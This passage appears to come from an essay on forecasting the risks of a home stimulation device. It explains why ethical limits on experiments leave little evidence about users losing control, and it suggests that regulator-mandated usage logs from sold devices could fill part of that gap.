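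No ethical study could reproduce the second forecast's scenario, in which a severely depressed person is alone with an uncapped button for two years. Researchers could test a capped version as a treatment, because the patients might benefit, but they would have to step in at the first sign of harm. They therefore couldn't observe loss of control, which means continuing past that point. They also can't test a device stronger than the safety limits allow, or wait to see whether a parent neglects their children. As a result, experiments provide the least direct evidence about the input with the largest effect on both forecasts.

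Selling home devices could provide some of the missing evidence. Each device would probably log every use, including by owners who stopped using it after a week. Regulators could require manufacturers to share the logs and to let independent researchers interview a random sample of owners and their families. Researchers could then estimate what share of owners lose control, but only after thousands of people had taken the risk.
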